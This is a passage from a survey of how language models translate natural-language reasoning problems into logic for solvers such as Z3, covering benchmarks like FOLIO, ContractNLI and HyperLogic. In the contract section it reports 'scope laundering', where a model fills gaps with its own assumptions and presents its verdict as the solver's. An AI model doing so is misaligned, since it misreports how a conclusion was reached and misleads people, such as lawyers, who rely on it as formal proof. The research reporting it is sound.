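"Either … or" causes similar disagreements. Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues told FOLIO's writers to use it only when exactly one of the two options is true, but the formulas don't follow this rule consistently. For example, Olausson and colleagues found "an animal is either a rabbit or a squirrel" translated with the inclusive "or". If the text then says that Max is a rabbit and the question is whether Max is a squirrel, a sensible reader answers no from knowing that no animal is both. The solver has only the formula, so it answers False if the "or" is exclusive and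 Uncertain if it is inclusive.

Few readers notice that sentences with two quantifiers are ambiguous. In "A child climbed every tree", an example from *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025), either one child climbed all the trees or different children climbed different trees. If the question is whether any single child climbed all the trees, a solver returns True for a formula with the first reading and Uncertain for a formula with the second. English speakers generally prefer the reading that follows the word order, here the one with a single child, but the vocabulary can override that preference. *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (2023) compared people's choices with those of language models of the time and found that people's preferences shifted with the words in the sentence, while the models' mostly did not. In most cases, a model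 that could produce one reading never produced the other, so its score depended heavily on which reading was marked correct in the benchmark.

### Rules with exceptions

"Birds fly" is what linguists call a generic, a sentence that expresses a regularity and remains true even though penguins exist. The obvious translation, ∀x (Bird(x) → Flies(x)), is false because it covers every bird, including penguins. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that a generic can't be read as a statement about most members of a group either. Most Canadians are right-handed, but "Canadians are right-handed" is false.

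People draw provisional conclusions from generic statements such as "birds fly". If they are told that Tweety is a bird, they conclude that Tweety flies, but they withdraw the conclusion when they learn that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins don't fly. In first-order logic, a new premise never removes a conclusion. If the translation says that all birds fly, adding the new facts about Tweety and penguins makes the premises contradictory.

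Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked 28 models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, whether conclusions like "Chuck is cute" follow deductively from "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat". The correct answer is no, since Chuck could be an exception. The models gave that answer only 25 percent of the time on average. When the premise was "All cats are cute", they correctly said yes 75 percent of the time. Most of them seem to have treated the two premises alike, though some may just have tended to say yes.

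Mistaking a generic for a universal rule doesn't count as an error when the benchmark's labels rest on the same reading. FOLIO tries to add qualifiers such as "that Dan knows" to sweeping statements, but deliberately keeps some generics, such as "Tigers eat other animals". One FOLIO problem shows how generics and background knowledge can combine. The premises say that a moth is not a butterfly, that butterflies have thin antennae, and that *Cerura vinula* is a moth. The conclusion is that *Cerura vinula* does not have thin antennae. FOLIO labels it Unknown because the text doesn't describe the antennae of moths, but GPT-4 answered True.

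GPT-4 may have wrongly inferred that only butterflies have thin antennae. It may also have relied on background knowledge that many moths have thick, feathery antennae, or taken the contrast between moths and butterflies as a hint, as a human reader might. Only the first is an error of deduction, and we can't identify the cause from the answer alone.

### What first-order logic expresses poorly

Even a perfect translator would have trouble with some ordinary sentences, such as "most books are paperback". *Know your exceptions* (2024), a paper on how to represent exceptions in formal systems, groups this sentence with other generalizations that allow exceptions. First-order logic can express "all", "at least one" and "at least five", but it has no quantifier for "most" and cannot define one that works for groups of every size. A translation that uses only the ordinary quantifiers therefore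 makes the sentence too weak or too strong.

FOLIO's guidelines tell annotators to ignore tense, so "Ana was a nurse" and "Ana is a nurse" both become Nurse(ana). If a solver also has the rule that all nurses are trained, it will conclude from either sentence that Ana is trained. A translation can represent time by adding an argument to each predicate, as in Nurse(ana, 2019), but then it also needs rules about which facts persist from one year to the next. FOLIO leaves out special logics for time and for possibility and necessity.

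Permission and obligation are equally awkward to translate. "The company must disclose the information" implies that the company may disclose it, but in first-order logic *MustDisclose* and *MayDisclose* are unrelated predicates until somebody adds a rule to connect them. Logicians have developed deontic logic to handle permission and obligation, but the tests described so far don't use it. This matters most in law, where the answer often depends on "may", "must" or "shall not".

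### Contracts and what they leave unsaid

The contract-law study *Know Your Limits*, presented at workshops of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, measured the gap between a sensible reading of real documents and what they strictly entail. Earlier sections used its comparison of models with Z3. Its data come from ContractNLI, which is built from 607 confidentiality agreements. Each example pairs a contract passage, the premise, with a statement to judge, the hypothesis. The labels Entailment, Contradiction and Neutral correspond to True, False and Uncertain.

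The original annotators had judged what a contract would normally mean. The researchers relabeled 400 examples by a stricter standard, under which a statement counts as Entailment only if the text guarantees it, without relying on outside legal knowledge or common business practice. For example, a clause that lets a provider terminate an agreement doesn't entail that the provider must give notice, even if providers normally do.

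The new standard changed 109 of the 400 labels, 89 of them to Neutral. A system that agreed with every original label would therefore score 73 percent against the new ones.

In one relabeled example, a contract's duties cover all information regardless of the way or form in which a party discloses it. The statement to be judged is that confidential information may include verbally conveyed information. Most readers would agree, since speech is a way of disclosing something, but the strict label is Neutral because the text doesn't say that speech counts. The researchers then added altered versions of such statements that the text does settle, in this case by replacing "verbally conveyed" with "recorded", which brought the dataset to 610 examples.

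The strict standard is hard to apply consistently. Two annotators agreed on 81 percent of the labels, and most of their disagreements were between Entailment and Neutral. The guidelines in *Know Your Limits* also depend on unstated rules. The paper treats "must disclose" as entailing "may disclose", which requires the extra rule that whatever is obligatory is permitted. Yet it labels the step from "may disclose confidential information to affiliates" to "may disclose confidential information" as Neutral, although the second sentence could mean only that some disclosure is allowed, which would follow from the first.

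The study compared each model's verdicts on its own formulas (model-run formal reasoning) with Z3's verdicts on the same formulas. It also tested direct classification, in which the model received the annotators' guidelines and gave a label.

| Model | Direct classification | Model-run formal reasoning | Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
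| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Model-run formal reasoning was the most accurate method for only three of the five models, although the researchers emphasize that it was the most accurate. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS did better when they answered directly, GPT-OSS by less than a point.

The scores are also less impressive when compared with a trivial strategy. According to the study, a program that always answered Neutral would be right 48 percent of the time, more often than Z3 was with formulas from DeepSeek or Llama. That figure matches 295 Neutral examples out of 610, but the study's label counts add up to only 500. If 500 is the true total, always answering Neutral would score 59 percent.

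#### Where the extra accuracy came from

The kinds of mistakes change a lot, which overall accuracy does not show. The table below gives the two most common errors as shares of all examples.

| Model and method | Neutral mistaken for Entailment | Entailment mistaken for Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, direct | 17.4% | 6.5% |
| GPT-OSS, model-run | 7.4% | 17.9% |
| GPT-OSS, Z3 | 8.2% | 18.1% |
| Qwen, direct | 25.9% | 1.3% |
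| Qwen, model-run | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| Qwen, Z3 | 12.6% | 14.9% |

When the models answered directly, they tended to read too much into the contract, even though the prompt included guidelines against this. When they used formulas, they more often failed to recognize what the contract did guarantee. GPT-OSS scored almost the same with direct classification and model-run reasoning, but the two methods mostly produced opposite kinds of errors.

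The study concludes that models can gain accuracy from assumptions that are not in the text. When a model's formulas have a gap and Z3 answers Neutral, the model may fill the gap and present its own verdict as the solver's. The study calls this scope laundering.

Under strict labels, supplying an assumption that is missing from the contract should usually produce a wrong answer, because the correct label is then Neutral. When filling a gap raises the score, the missing piece is often something that the contract says but the translation lost. Qwen's results suggest that it both restored lost content and added assumptions the contract lacks. Its own verdicts missed fewer entailments than Z3's, by 5.3 points, but wrongly reported more, by 2.8 points. The first difference may be larger than it appears, because Z3's errors in the table leave out formulas that failed to run. In either case, Qwen's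 verdict doesn't follow from the formulas, and a lawyer who trusted it as a formal proof would be misled.

The numbers for Claude are harder to interpret because they conflict. Its solver accuracy of 74.5 percent implies errors on 25.5 percent of the examples, but the published breakdown of those errors adds up to only 12 percent. If the breakdown is right, Z3 did better with Claude's formulas than Claude did on its own. Claude's lead over Z3, the largest in the study that failed translations cannot explain, would then disappear.

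The translation prompt also put the models at a disadvantage by instructing them to write down the assumptions that hold in legal contracts, which the annotators had to ignore. In one case, the contract required a party to return all materials on request, and the statement to be checked was that the party could keep some information afterward. The model added rules about permissions, duties to return materials and clauses that outlast the contract, none of which came from the text. The study classifies these rules as invented axioms, which is fair, but the prompt had called for something similar.

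### Is adding a premise good reading or bad translation?

People leave things out because they expect others to fill the gaps. Feng and Bikakis (2026), in *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty*, give the example of concluding from a forecast of rain that you should take an umbrella. The forecast doesn't entail the advice unless you add that rain is a reason to carry an umbrella. Some gaps are so small that readers don't notice them. *NL2LOGIC* (2026) reports that its system, which translates one sentence at a time, turns "John is the father of Alice" and "John is the parent of Alice" into unrelated predicates, so a solver can't derive the second from the first. The LINC experiment had the same kind of gap, a missing statement that Harry is a person.

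*A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026) treats filling these gaps as part of the task. If the premises entail neither the statement nor its negation, the system adds commonsense premises until they entail one of the two. A language model proposes each new premise and checks whether it is sensible and relevant, and the method assumes that common sense doesn't contradict the text. Under this approach, an answer of Uncertain about the umbrella means that the system still needs to add premises.

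The objection to letting a model add premises is that, with enough freedom, it can reach almost any answer. The same model proposes and approves each premise, so a false belief can pass both steps. In a contract, the missing premise may be exactly what the parties would argue about in court. The shorter workshop abstract of *Know Your Limits* says the main difficulty is "the absence of a clear boundary between valid inference and unjustified assumption", rather than hallucination.

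Much of the disagreement is about what the test should measure. If it should measure what a sensible person would conclude, a model should assume that fathers are parents. If it should measure only what the text guarantees, the model can still use that rule, because it follows from the meaning of "father", but it can't assume a rule about normal business practice. Many facts fall between these cases, and a benchmark that doesn't state its policy will penalize some models for making sensible assumptions and others for being strict. FOLIO tries to include the necessary background in the text and the formulas, such as the rule that if place A is inside B and B is inside C, then A is inside C, but the audit shows that some is missing.

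### Better answer keys

The corrected version of FOLIO marks each ambiguous item, names the kind of ambiguity and records which reading the formula follows. Researchers can then report a separate score for the unambiguous items. On MALLS, counting only those items raises Gemma's score from 86.0 to 93.9 percent. A benchmark could also accept a formula for any defensible reading, as the grammar-based checker FOL-Proof does. That would be a fairer test, but somebody has to list the readings, and a long list may include some that no speaker would intend.

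The corrected FOLIO has a field for unstated facts, which contains the background formula that a conclusion needs. A test can run the solver with and without this formula and report both answers. For the Olympic problem in the previous section, "Uncertain from the text, True if Tokyo means the Tokyo Games" would have been a better result than either model's answer. The background facts should come from the benchmark and stay separate from the model's translation, so that anyone can see which premises came from the text.

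Checking a whole benchmark by hand takes a lot of work, but a language model can help choose which items to check first. When Gemma judged FOLIO's formulas, it rejected only about 3 percent of the correct ones. In a simulation by Brunello and colleagues, Gemma suggested corrections and a perfect reviewer checked the doubtful items first. The reviewer needed to check about 20 percent of FOLIO to make 90 percent of its formulas correct, and 5 percent of MALLS. Checking the original items in random order took 76 percent. The reduction comes partly from accepting Gemma's suggestions on unchecked items, so a benchmark repaired this way might favor Gemma's readings.

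Outside benchmarks, there is no answer key, so a person has to decide which assumptions are acceptable. *Know Your Limits* proposes starting from a Neutral result and having a solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change it. A lawyer would then accept or reject these assumptions instead of listing all the relevant background in advance. The researchers haven't built this system, and it would need to restrict what counts as an assumption. Otherwise the smallest addition is always the disputed statement itself, which is what GPT-5 added in the two-stage experiment.

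Feng and Bikakis built a more limited program that chooses between two candidates for the missing part of an argument and records which links in meaning it assumed between the formulas. It averages over the possible links instead of relying on the most likely one. Averaging raised accuracy by 3 to 31 points on five tasks, but mostly by breaking ties. When ties earned half credit, the gain was between 0.5 and 6 points.

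## Which stage limits current models?

The limiting stage depends on the text, the length of the proof and the model. On short template sentences, the strongest models of 2025 make almost no mistakes at either stage. When a proof needs many steps, or a puzzle allows a huge number of arrangements, inference in prose tends to fail before translation does. On passages that people wrote freely, translation is usually the weaker stage, and small models have trouble translating almost any text.

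### Benchmarks that can no longer tell

In *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models...*, Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026) gave four models from 2025 one attempt at each problem by reasoning in prose and one by translating it for a solver. They allowed no repair or voting, and replaced any translation that didn't run with a random guess. Each cell gives the prose score, then the solver score.

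| Model | ProofWriter | LogicalDeduction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.4% / 98.7% | 100% / 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.4% / 98.7% | 99.7% / 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.9% / 98.6% | 100% / 99.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.6% / 98.7% | 100% / 99.6% |

All four models scored 100 percent on PrOntoQA, both with and without the solver. On ProofWriter, the solver's lead has shrunk from about 26 points with GPT-4 in 2023 to between zero and two points.

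Even these small differences may not reflect ability, because the translation prompts contained three worked examples and the prose prompts had none. When Wang and colleagues added examples to the prose prompt, GPT-5 reached 99.6 percent on ProofWriter, above the 98.7 percent it scored with the solver. The solver score means eight wrong answers out of 600, and Gemini, Claude and GPT-5 all got eight wrong in practically every solver run. Three models are unlikely to make exactly eight unrelated translation errors each, so the same eight problems probably have wrong labels or don't suit the solver set-up.

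Newer models also score close to the achievable maximum on other benchmarks. *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all from mid-2026, on 200 examples from each of seven older benchmarks. On three sets of generated puzzles, every score was between 97 and 100 percent. On FOLIO, the scores were between 84.5 and 86.0 percent, but even perfect reasoning would score only about 90 percent because some of the labels are wrong. We can therefore learn little about either stage from the remaining gap.

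### Longer proofs

ProofWriter and PrOntoQA problems need at most five steps of inference. Wang and colleagues generated longer problems, of up to 17 steps, with the procedure used to create ProverQA. A program builds the proof, and a language model turns its formulas into a short story. The percentages are based on 300 problems at each length, and the two right-hand columns exclude problems labeled Uncertain.

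| Steps | Prose, all | Solver, all | Prose, True or False | Solver, True or False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% | 93% | 94% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% | 83% | 85% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% | 67% | 75% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% | 51% | 63% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% | 36% | 57% |

Wang and colleagues do not name the model behind these scores. The model was probably GPT-5, because their separate analysis of GPT-5's prose errors covers 15 wrong answers at one to two steps and 34 at three to five, close to the 14 and 30 in this table.

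Both methods make more errors as proofs get longer, and nearly all of their errors are on problems that have a definite answer. At 14 to 17 steps, the solver route missed only 2 of the 119 Uncertain problems but 77 of the other 181. When a translation fails to run, the answer is a random guess, so many such failures would have produced more errors on the Uncertain problems. Most of the 77 translations must therefore have run but lost a link that the proof needed. Prose reasoning missed 115 of the same 181, so translation failed less often than prose inference on long proofs, though it still failed on more than two in five.

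The size of the solver's lead is less certain, because the two prompts treated unstated facts differently. In one problem from the deepest level, several rules apply to bakers, such as "Any baker who bakes cake or tests recipes sells products". The facts are about someone called Mason, but the text never states that he is a baker. The label is True, although the proof works only if he is one. The translation prompt ruled out predicates for categories like "baker", so the rules in the formulas applied to everyone. The prose prompt allowed only explicit premises, so a model that followed it should have answered Uncertain and been marked wrong. Longer proofs use more rules and are therefore more likely to depend on an unstated category, so some of the 14-point gap may come from the difference in instructions.

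Two other features of the data may bias the comparison in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that texts generated from formulas may suit solvers, and they call the measured advantage an upper bound. But they also discarded problems on which a language model's prose answer disagreed with the solver's, which removes some of the problems that are hardest to solve by prose reasoning.

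It is also unclear how many of the prose failures were failures of inference. Four language models sorted 169 of GPT-5's wrong answers and put 76 percent of them under "reasoning error", a category that includes misread premises as well as invalid steps. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, misread a premise in a LogicalDeduction puzzle. The text said that a limousine was older than a sedan, but the model wrote that it was newer, then concluded that the hatchback, rather than the limousine, was the second-oldest vehicle. A solver given the same incorrect constraint would also have gone wrong.

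### Irrelevant sentences and surprising facts

Irrelevant material might hurt prose reasoning more than solver-based reasoning, because a solver can ignore formulas it doesn't need. Wang and colleagues tested this on the problems with six to nine steps. Adding copies of facts and rules with other people's names had no clear effect on either method. As they added more unrelated facts and rules, prose accuracy fell from 83.0 to 77.0 percent and solver accuracy from 86.7 to 83.7 percent.

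They conclude that the solver is more resistant to distraction. However, the scores on the original problems were 78.7 percent in prose and 84.0 percent with the solver. Even the heaviest distraction left both methods within two points of their original scores, and light distraction apparently raised them. Unless the original texts already contained distractors, most of these changes are probably due to chance.

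In older models, it was translation that suffered. Hoppe and colleagues put irrelevant sentences in front of 520 yes-or-no problems from a collection called LogicBench. They also made 160 counterfactual problems by inserting a "not" that contradicts common sense and reverses the right answer. For example, a text might state that men are not mortal. Of their seven models, all from 2024, GPT-4o-mini was among the best:

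| Version of the problems | Prose | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 84% |
| With encyclopedia sentences | 80% | 82% |
| With logical statements ("All dresses are clothes") | 81% | 73% |
| With truisms ("True is not false") | 82% | 79% |
| Counterfactual | 68% | 64% |

GPT-4o-mini could ignore an irrelevant sentence like "True is not false" when it reasoned in prose. When translating, it tried to turn the sentence into a formula, but the grammar had no symbol for "true". Across the models, irrelevant sentences hurt performance mainly by causing syntax errors like this one. On most versions, the translations that ran gave better answers than reasoning in prose.

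Both methods scored 12 to 13 points lower on average on the counterfactual problems. The execution rate stayed the same or improved, so the extra errors in the solver route came from translations that ran but had the wrong meaning. The solver uses only the formulas it is given, so the model must have mistranslated the text, perhaps by substituting familiar facts for what the text said. Part of the drop came from a change in the mix of answers. About 65 percent of the original problems had the answer "no", compared with half of the counterfactual ones, so a model that leaned toward "no" would have lost points without reasoning any worse.

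As in the earlier repair experiments, feedback on faulty formulas reduced syntax errors but did not consistently raise accuracy. When GPT-4o-mini received exact error messages, its accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent on the problems with logical statements and fell from 82 to 78 percent on those with encyclopedia sentences. Hoppe and colleagues also tried warnings about possible errors of meaning, such as a predicate that appears in the question but not in the premises. On the original problems, GPT-4o-mini's formulas triggered 161 warnings, and one round of correction resolved 54 of them.

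A more tolerant solver doesn't remove the problem either. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that accepts small mismatches between formulas, yet most of its failures came from translation. These included mishandled distracting sentences, different names for the same predicate, and mistranslated questions that gave the inference the wrong goal.

### Text that people wrote

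Li and colleagues judged SymbCoT's translations by their solver scores, which depend heavily on the type of text. With GPT-4, the scores were 90.5 percent on PrOntoQA and 96.0 percent on LogicalDeduction, but only 73.8 percent on FOLIO and 43.0 percent on AR-LSAT. DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues also examined SymbCoT's failures on FOLIO and AR-LSAT, and they call translation errors "a major source" of failures on both.

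The solver scores are weaker evidence than they seem. All five of GPT-4's "translation accuracy" scores match the scores the same paper lists for Logic-LM, so they may not be a separate measurement of SymbCoT's translator. Finding a faulty formula in a failed problem also doesn't prove that the formula caused the failure. On FOLIO, GPT-4 scored higher than the solver when it did the inference itself with SymbCoT (78.2 percent), so it apparently reached correct answers despite some of the bad formulas.

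The same paper's comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, is more informative. Each cell gives the score for chain of thought, then for Logic-LM.

| Dataset | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 97.7% / 87.8% | 99.6% / 84.2% |
| ProofWriter | 56.8% / 82.1% | 86.3% / 84.4% |
| LogicalDeduction | 72.7% / 90.6% | 86.5% / 99.5% |
| FOLIO | 74.6% / 72.5% | 93.0% / 72.5% |
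| AR-LSAT | 42.5% / 40.4% | 76.9% / 62.1% |

Switching to R1 raised the prose score on FOLIO by 18 points but did not change the solver score. On AR-LSAT, the prose score rose by 34 points and the solver score by 22. Some of that solver gain may also come from prose, if Li and colleagues kept Logic-LM's chain-of-thought fallback. Training a model to reason at length evidently improved its prose answers much more than its formulas. For R1, translation had become the weaker stage on both human-written datasets.

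R1's 93.0 percent on FOLIO is suspiciously high. It exceeds the roughly 90 percent that should be the maximum given the wrong labels, and it is seven points above the best of the three 2026 models in *HyperLogic*. R1 may have seen some of the problems in training. If so, the true gap between prose and solver is smaller, but the solver route still shows no gain.

The low solver scores on template text have another cause: the sentences are simple, but the formal language was an obstacle. When Li and colleagues used Pyke, R1 scored about 84 percent on both PrOntoQA and ProofWriter. Wang and colleagues used Z3 and Prolog, with a program that converted the model's formulas into the solver's notation, and R1 scored 100 percent on PrOntoQA and 98.6 percent on ProofWriter. Nobody has shown that changing the notation helps as much on FOLIO, where the wording leaves links unstated.

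### Puzzles too large for prose

Zhang, Peng and colleagues built HyperLogic because the older benchmarks no longer separated good models. Undergraduates who had studied logic wrote short problems in Chinese, and AI agents rewrote them to make them harder. Two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, then independently translated each problem into constraints, and solvers computed the answers. A human expert, assisted by an AI agent, reviewed the results. ProofWriter and ProverQA instead start with the formulas, which guarantees that the text has a neat translation.

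The review shows that translation is still hard for strong models. When the two translations led to the same answer, both were correct only 58.7 percent of the time. Both needed correction in 27.0 percent of these cases, and the text was ambiguous in the other 14.3 percent. Agreement between two of the best models of mid-2026 was therefore poor evidence that either had translated the text faithfully. When the answers differed, at least one translation needed correction in 86.4 percent of cases. The texts are long, averaging about 3,300 Chinese characters in the easier set and 8,700 in the harder one, so a single error can spoil an otherwise good translation.

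#### Answering directly

The easier set, HyperLogic-Base, contains 195 problems with 922 sub-questions, which models answer without tools. A problem counts as solved only if the model answers every sub-question correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 77.6 percent, Claude Opus 5 74.2 percent and the other five models between 44.6 and 57.9 percent. Some of the spread comes from output limits rather than logic, since GLM-5.3 reached its limit without a usable answer in 99 of its 585 runs.

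Another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sorted the wrong answers by cause. For every model, at least half of the errors were valid cases left out or invalid cases included. Misread rules or conditions made up 12 to 26 percent. The two best models had the highest share of misreadings because they made fewer errors of other kinds. Combining these shares with the error rates on sub-questions, excluding GLM-5.3, shows that misreading caused errors on about 1.5 to 4 percent of the sub-questions for each model. Mistakes in tracking cases caused errors on about 4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 16 percent for Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro. Most of the difference between strong and weak models therefore came from inference.

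The categories are hard to separate, because a model that includes an invalid case may have overlooked the sentence that rules it out. But most models left out valid cases far more often than they included invalid ones, and overlooking a rule can't explain that.

#### Writing a program

HyperLogic-Hard has 100 problems with so many interlocking possibilities that working through them in prose is impractical. Zhang, Peng and colleagues compared the model's direct answers with its answers when it could write and run any code, and when it also had the library that the two translating agents had used. That library lets a model declare constraints and leaves the search to solvers.

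| Model (2026) | Direct answer | With code | With code and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.6% | 55.7% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7% | 40.3% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.0% | 39.3% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.3% | 26.0% | 20.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 5.0% | 26.0% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.0% | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.0% | 20.7% | 31.3% |

Running code raised every score by 17 to 40 points, so difficulty with the search kept the models from solving these problems directly. Even with a program doing the search, the best model failed on more than two in five problems.

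Some of the remaining failures may come from programming rather than translation. Without the library, six of the seven models mostly wrote ordinary Python that listed candidate arrangements and filtered them with handwritten rules. Such a program can contain a bug or run too slowly. The library removes much of that work but has to be learned. In pairs of attempts where the model had actually written library code, GLM-5.3 improved from 51.6 to 74.2 percent with the library, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 59.3 to 42.6 percent. The two best models did equally well with or without the library, which suggests that their remaining errors had more to do with understanding the problem than with the tool.

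Some questions were also hard to put in a form a program could use. Scores were lowest, at 15.3 percent with or without the library, on questions that asked for a minimal set of contradictory rules. Removing any one rule from such a set resolves the contradiction.

Handing the search to a solver doesn't always help. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2025) compared writing programs with answering directly on four kinds of constraint problem, including calendar scheduling, and models did worse when they wrote programs. Many of these problems were evidently small enough for models to solve in prose.

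The same study tested whether translation copes better than direct answering as problems grow, which is commonly expected because the amount to translate grows only in proportion to the text. Both methods failed quickly as constraints were added, though direct answers did not in calendar scheduling, the easiest kind of problem. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, Python programs solved the 20% of problems with the most constraints less than half as often as the 20% with the fewest, even after the models had revised their code.

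### Small models

A small model may reason well in prose and still be unable to write usable formulas. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 nano scored 98.8 percent on ProofWriter in prose and 45.0 percent with a solver. On PrOntoQA it scored 99.6 percent in prose and 59.0 percent with a solver. Wang and colleagues used a random guess as the answer whenever a translation failed to run. If nearly all the translations that ran gave correct answers, then fewer than one in five ran on either dataset.

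Open models with one to four billion parameters often failed in the same way. The versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters produced almost nothing a solver could run, because they kept working through the problem in prose.

Wang and colleagues conclude that open models of 14 to 32 billion parameters can nearly match GPT-5 as translators. Qwen3-32B's scores with a solver, between 95.0 and 97.6 percent on the three datasets, fit this conclusion. But Gemma 3 27B scored only 88.8 percent on ProofWriter, 89.6 percent on PrOntoQA and 80.7 percent on LogicalDeduction, and it did better on the last two when it reasoned in prose.

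#### Listing the predicates first

A small model that knows the notation may still use a symbol inconsistently, as GPT-4 did with *Summer* in the LINC experiment. In *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026), Thatikonda, Han and colleagues tried to prevent this in four models with three to four billion parameters. They first trained the models on ProofWriter translations written by GPT-4o and on FOLIO's reference formulas. They then had the models list their predicates in one step and write the formulas in another.

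These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a model from 2025. Each cell gives the execution rate, then the overall accuracy, with failed translations counted as wrong.

| Dataset | Examples in the prompt only | After training | Training and two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 42.7% / 35.5% | 95.0% / 92.8% | 96.5% / 94.2% |
| PrOntoQA | 2.8% / 1.2% | 62.2% / 51.6% | 80.6% / 64.4% |
| ProverQA (hard) | 0% / 0% | 64.8% / 40.8% | 70.4% / 43.0% |
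| FOLIO | 6.4% / 3.5% | 60.1% / 40.4% | 58.1% / 38.4% |

Training brought most of the improvement. The two stages helped mainly on PrOntoQA and ProverQA, which were not used for training, and the effect varied by model. On ProverQA, Phi-4-mini's accuracy rose from 24.4 to 31.0 percent, while Qwen2.5-3B's fell slightly. On FOLIO, no model exceeded 41 percent, and about a third of Qwen3-4B's runnable translations still gave a wrong answer.

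#### Building formulas from a grammar

*NL2LOGIC* goes further and doesn't have the model write logical notation at all. The model identifies the outermost structure of a sentence, such as "either … or", and rewrites the parts as separate sentences. It repeats this on each part until only simple statements remain, and a program assembles the formula. The method can fail by getting stuck in a loop. For example, given "John is unable to walk", the model sometimes extracted a "not", rewrote the rest as "John is not unable to walk", and then kept repeating itself.

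The method raised the execution rate to 99 percent for all 13 models tested when it was used inside Logic-LM. The models were from 2024 and had between 0.5 and 27 billion parameters. On ProofWriter, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 40 to 91 percent. The model's execution rate was already 90 percent without the method, so most of the gain came from better formulas rather than repaired syntax.

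On FOLIO the same model reached only 38 percent, and none of the 13 exceeded 41 percent. A program that always gave the same label would get about a third right. The method could also lower the accuracy of larger models. In a separate comparison, Gemma 2 27B scored 61 percent on FOLIO when a grammar only restricted which symbols it could write next, and 40 percent when it broke each sentence into parts. Translating sentences one by one makes it harder to use the same predicates throughout a story, and FOLIO's proofs depend on those shared predicates.

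## Can a solver check the reasoning that a model writes in prose?

In the tests described so far, a solver does the inference. In another design, the model reasons in prose and the solver checks each step. A translator, usually a second language model, first turns the problem and every written step into formulas.

### Three steps, two rejections

Suppose a text states that all nurses are trained, Ana is a nurse, Ben is trained, and Ana is Carl's mother. We ask a model whether Carl has a trained parent, and it writes three steps and answers yes.

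| Step in prose | Formula to prove | Could it be false while the premises are true? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is a nurse, so she is trained | Trained(ana) | No | Accepted |
| Ben is trained, so he is a nurse | Nurse(ben) | Yes, Ben may be a trained plumber | Rejected |
| Ana is Carl's mother, so she is his parent | Parent(ana, carl) | Yes, no formula connects *Mother* with *Parent* | Rejected |

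The step about Ben is invalid because it reverses the rule. The step about Carl is sensible but relies on the unstated fact that mothers are parents. In both cases, the prover can prove neither the formula nor its negation. Adding the premise "every mother is a parent" would make the step about Carl provable, but adding "all trained people are nurses" would do the same for the step about Ben, and the prover can't determine which premise is reasonable.

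If the translator writes the nurse rule backwards, as ∀x (Trained(x) → Nurse(x)), the prover accepts the bad step about Ben, which is a miss, and rejects the good step about Ana, which is a false alarm.

### An earlier form: explanations checked in Isabelle

In *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) checked short explanations rather than whole chains of thought. In one example, the premise describes a woman playing the violin, the hypothesis is that a woman is playing an instrument, and the explanation is "A violin is an instrument". A language model translates all three and drafts a proof for Isabelle. If the proof fails, the model receives the failed step and rewrites the explanation, up to ten times.

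With GPT-4, the share of explanations that Isabelle accepted rose from 36 to 84 percent on e-SNLI, where each explanation is one sentence. It rose from 12 to 55 percent on QASC, where explanations typically have two sentences, and from 2 to 37 percent on WorldTree, where they have up to 16.

Syntax errors in the translation often prevented a proof, so the low starting figures don't mean that most of the original explanations were illogical. Isabelle also treats the explanation as an assumption, so a false one such as "every woman plays an instrument" would pass, since the hypothesis follows from it.

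### How MATP checks a chain of thought

*Beyond Correctness* presents MATP, short for Multi-step Automatic Theorem Proving, which works as follows:

1. The model under test reasons step by step and decides whether a conclusion is True or False. MATP splits the reasoning into sentences and drops hedged ones, such as those containing "possible".
2. GPT-4o translates the premises, the steps and the conclusion together, which makes it more likely to use the same predicates throughout.
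3. The theorem prover Vampire tests the conclusion. If the formulas don't run, or the verdict differs from the benchmark's label, GPT-4o translates everything again. After three failed attempts, MATP gives up on the problem.
4. Vampire tests each step against the premises in the same way and labels it True, False or Unknown.
5. MATP collects the True steps, leaving out any that follow from those already collected. Vampire then tests whether the collected steps establish the correct answer by themselves.

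The results place each chain in one of six classes:

| | Every step is True | Some step is False or Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, steps prove it | Fully sound | Sound apart from stray errors |
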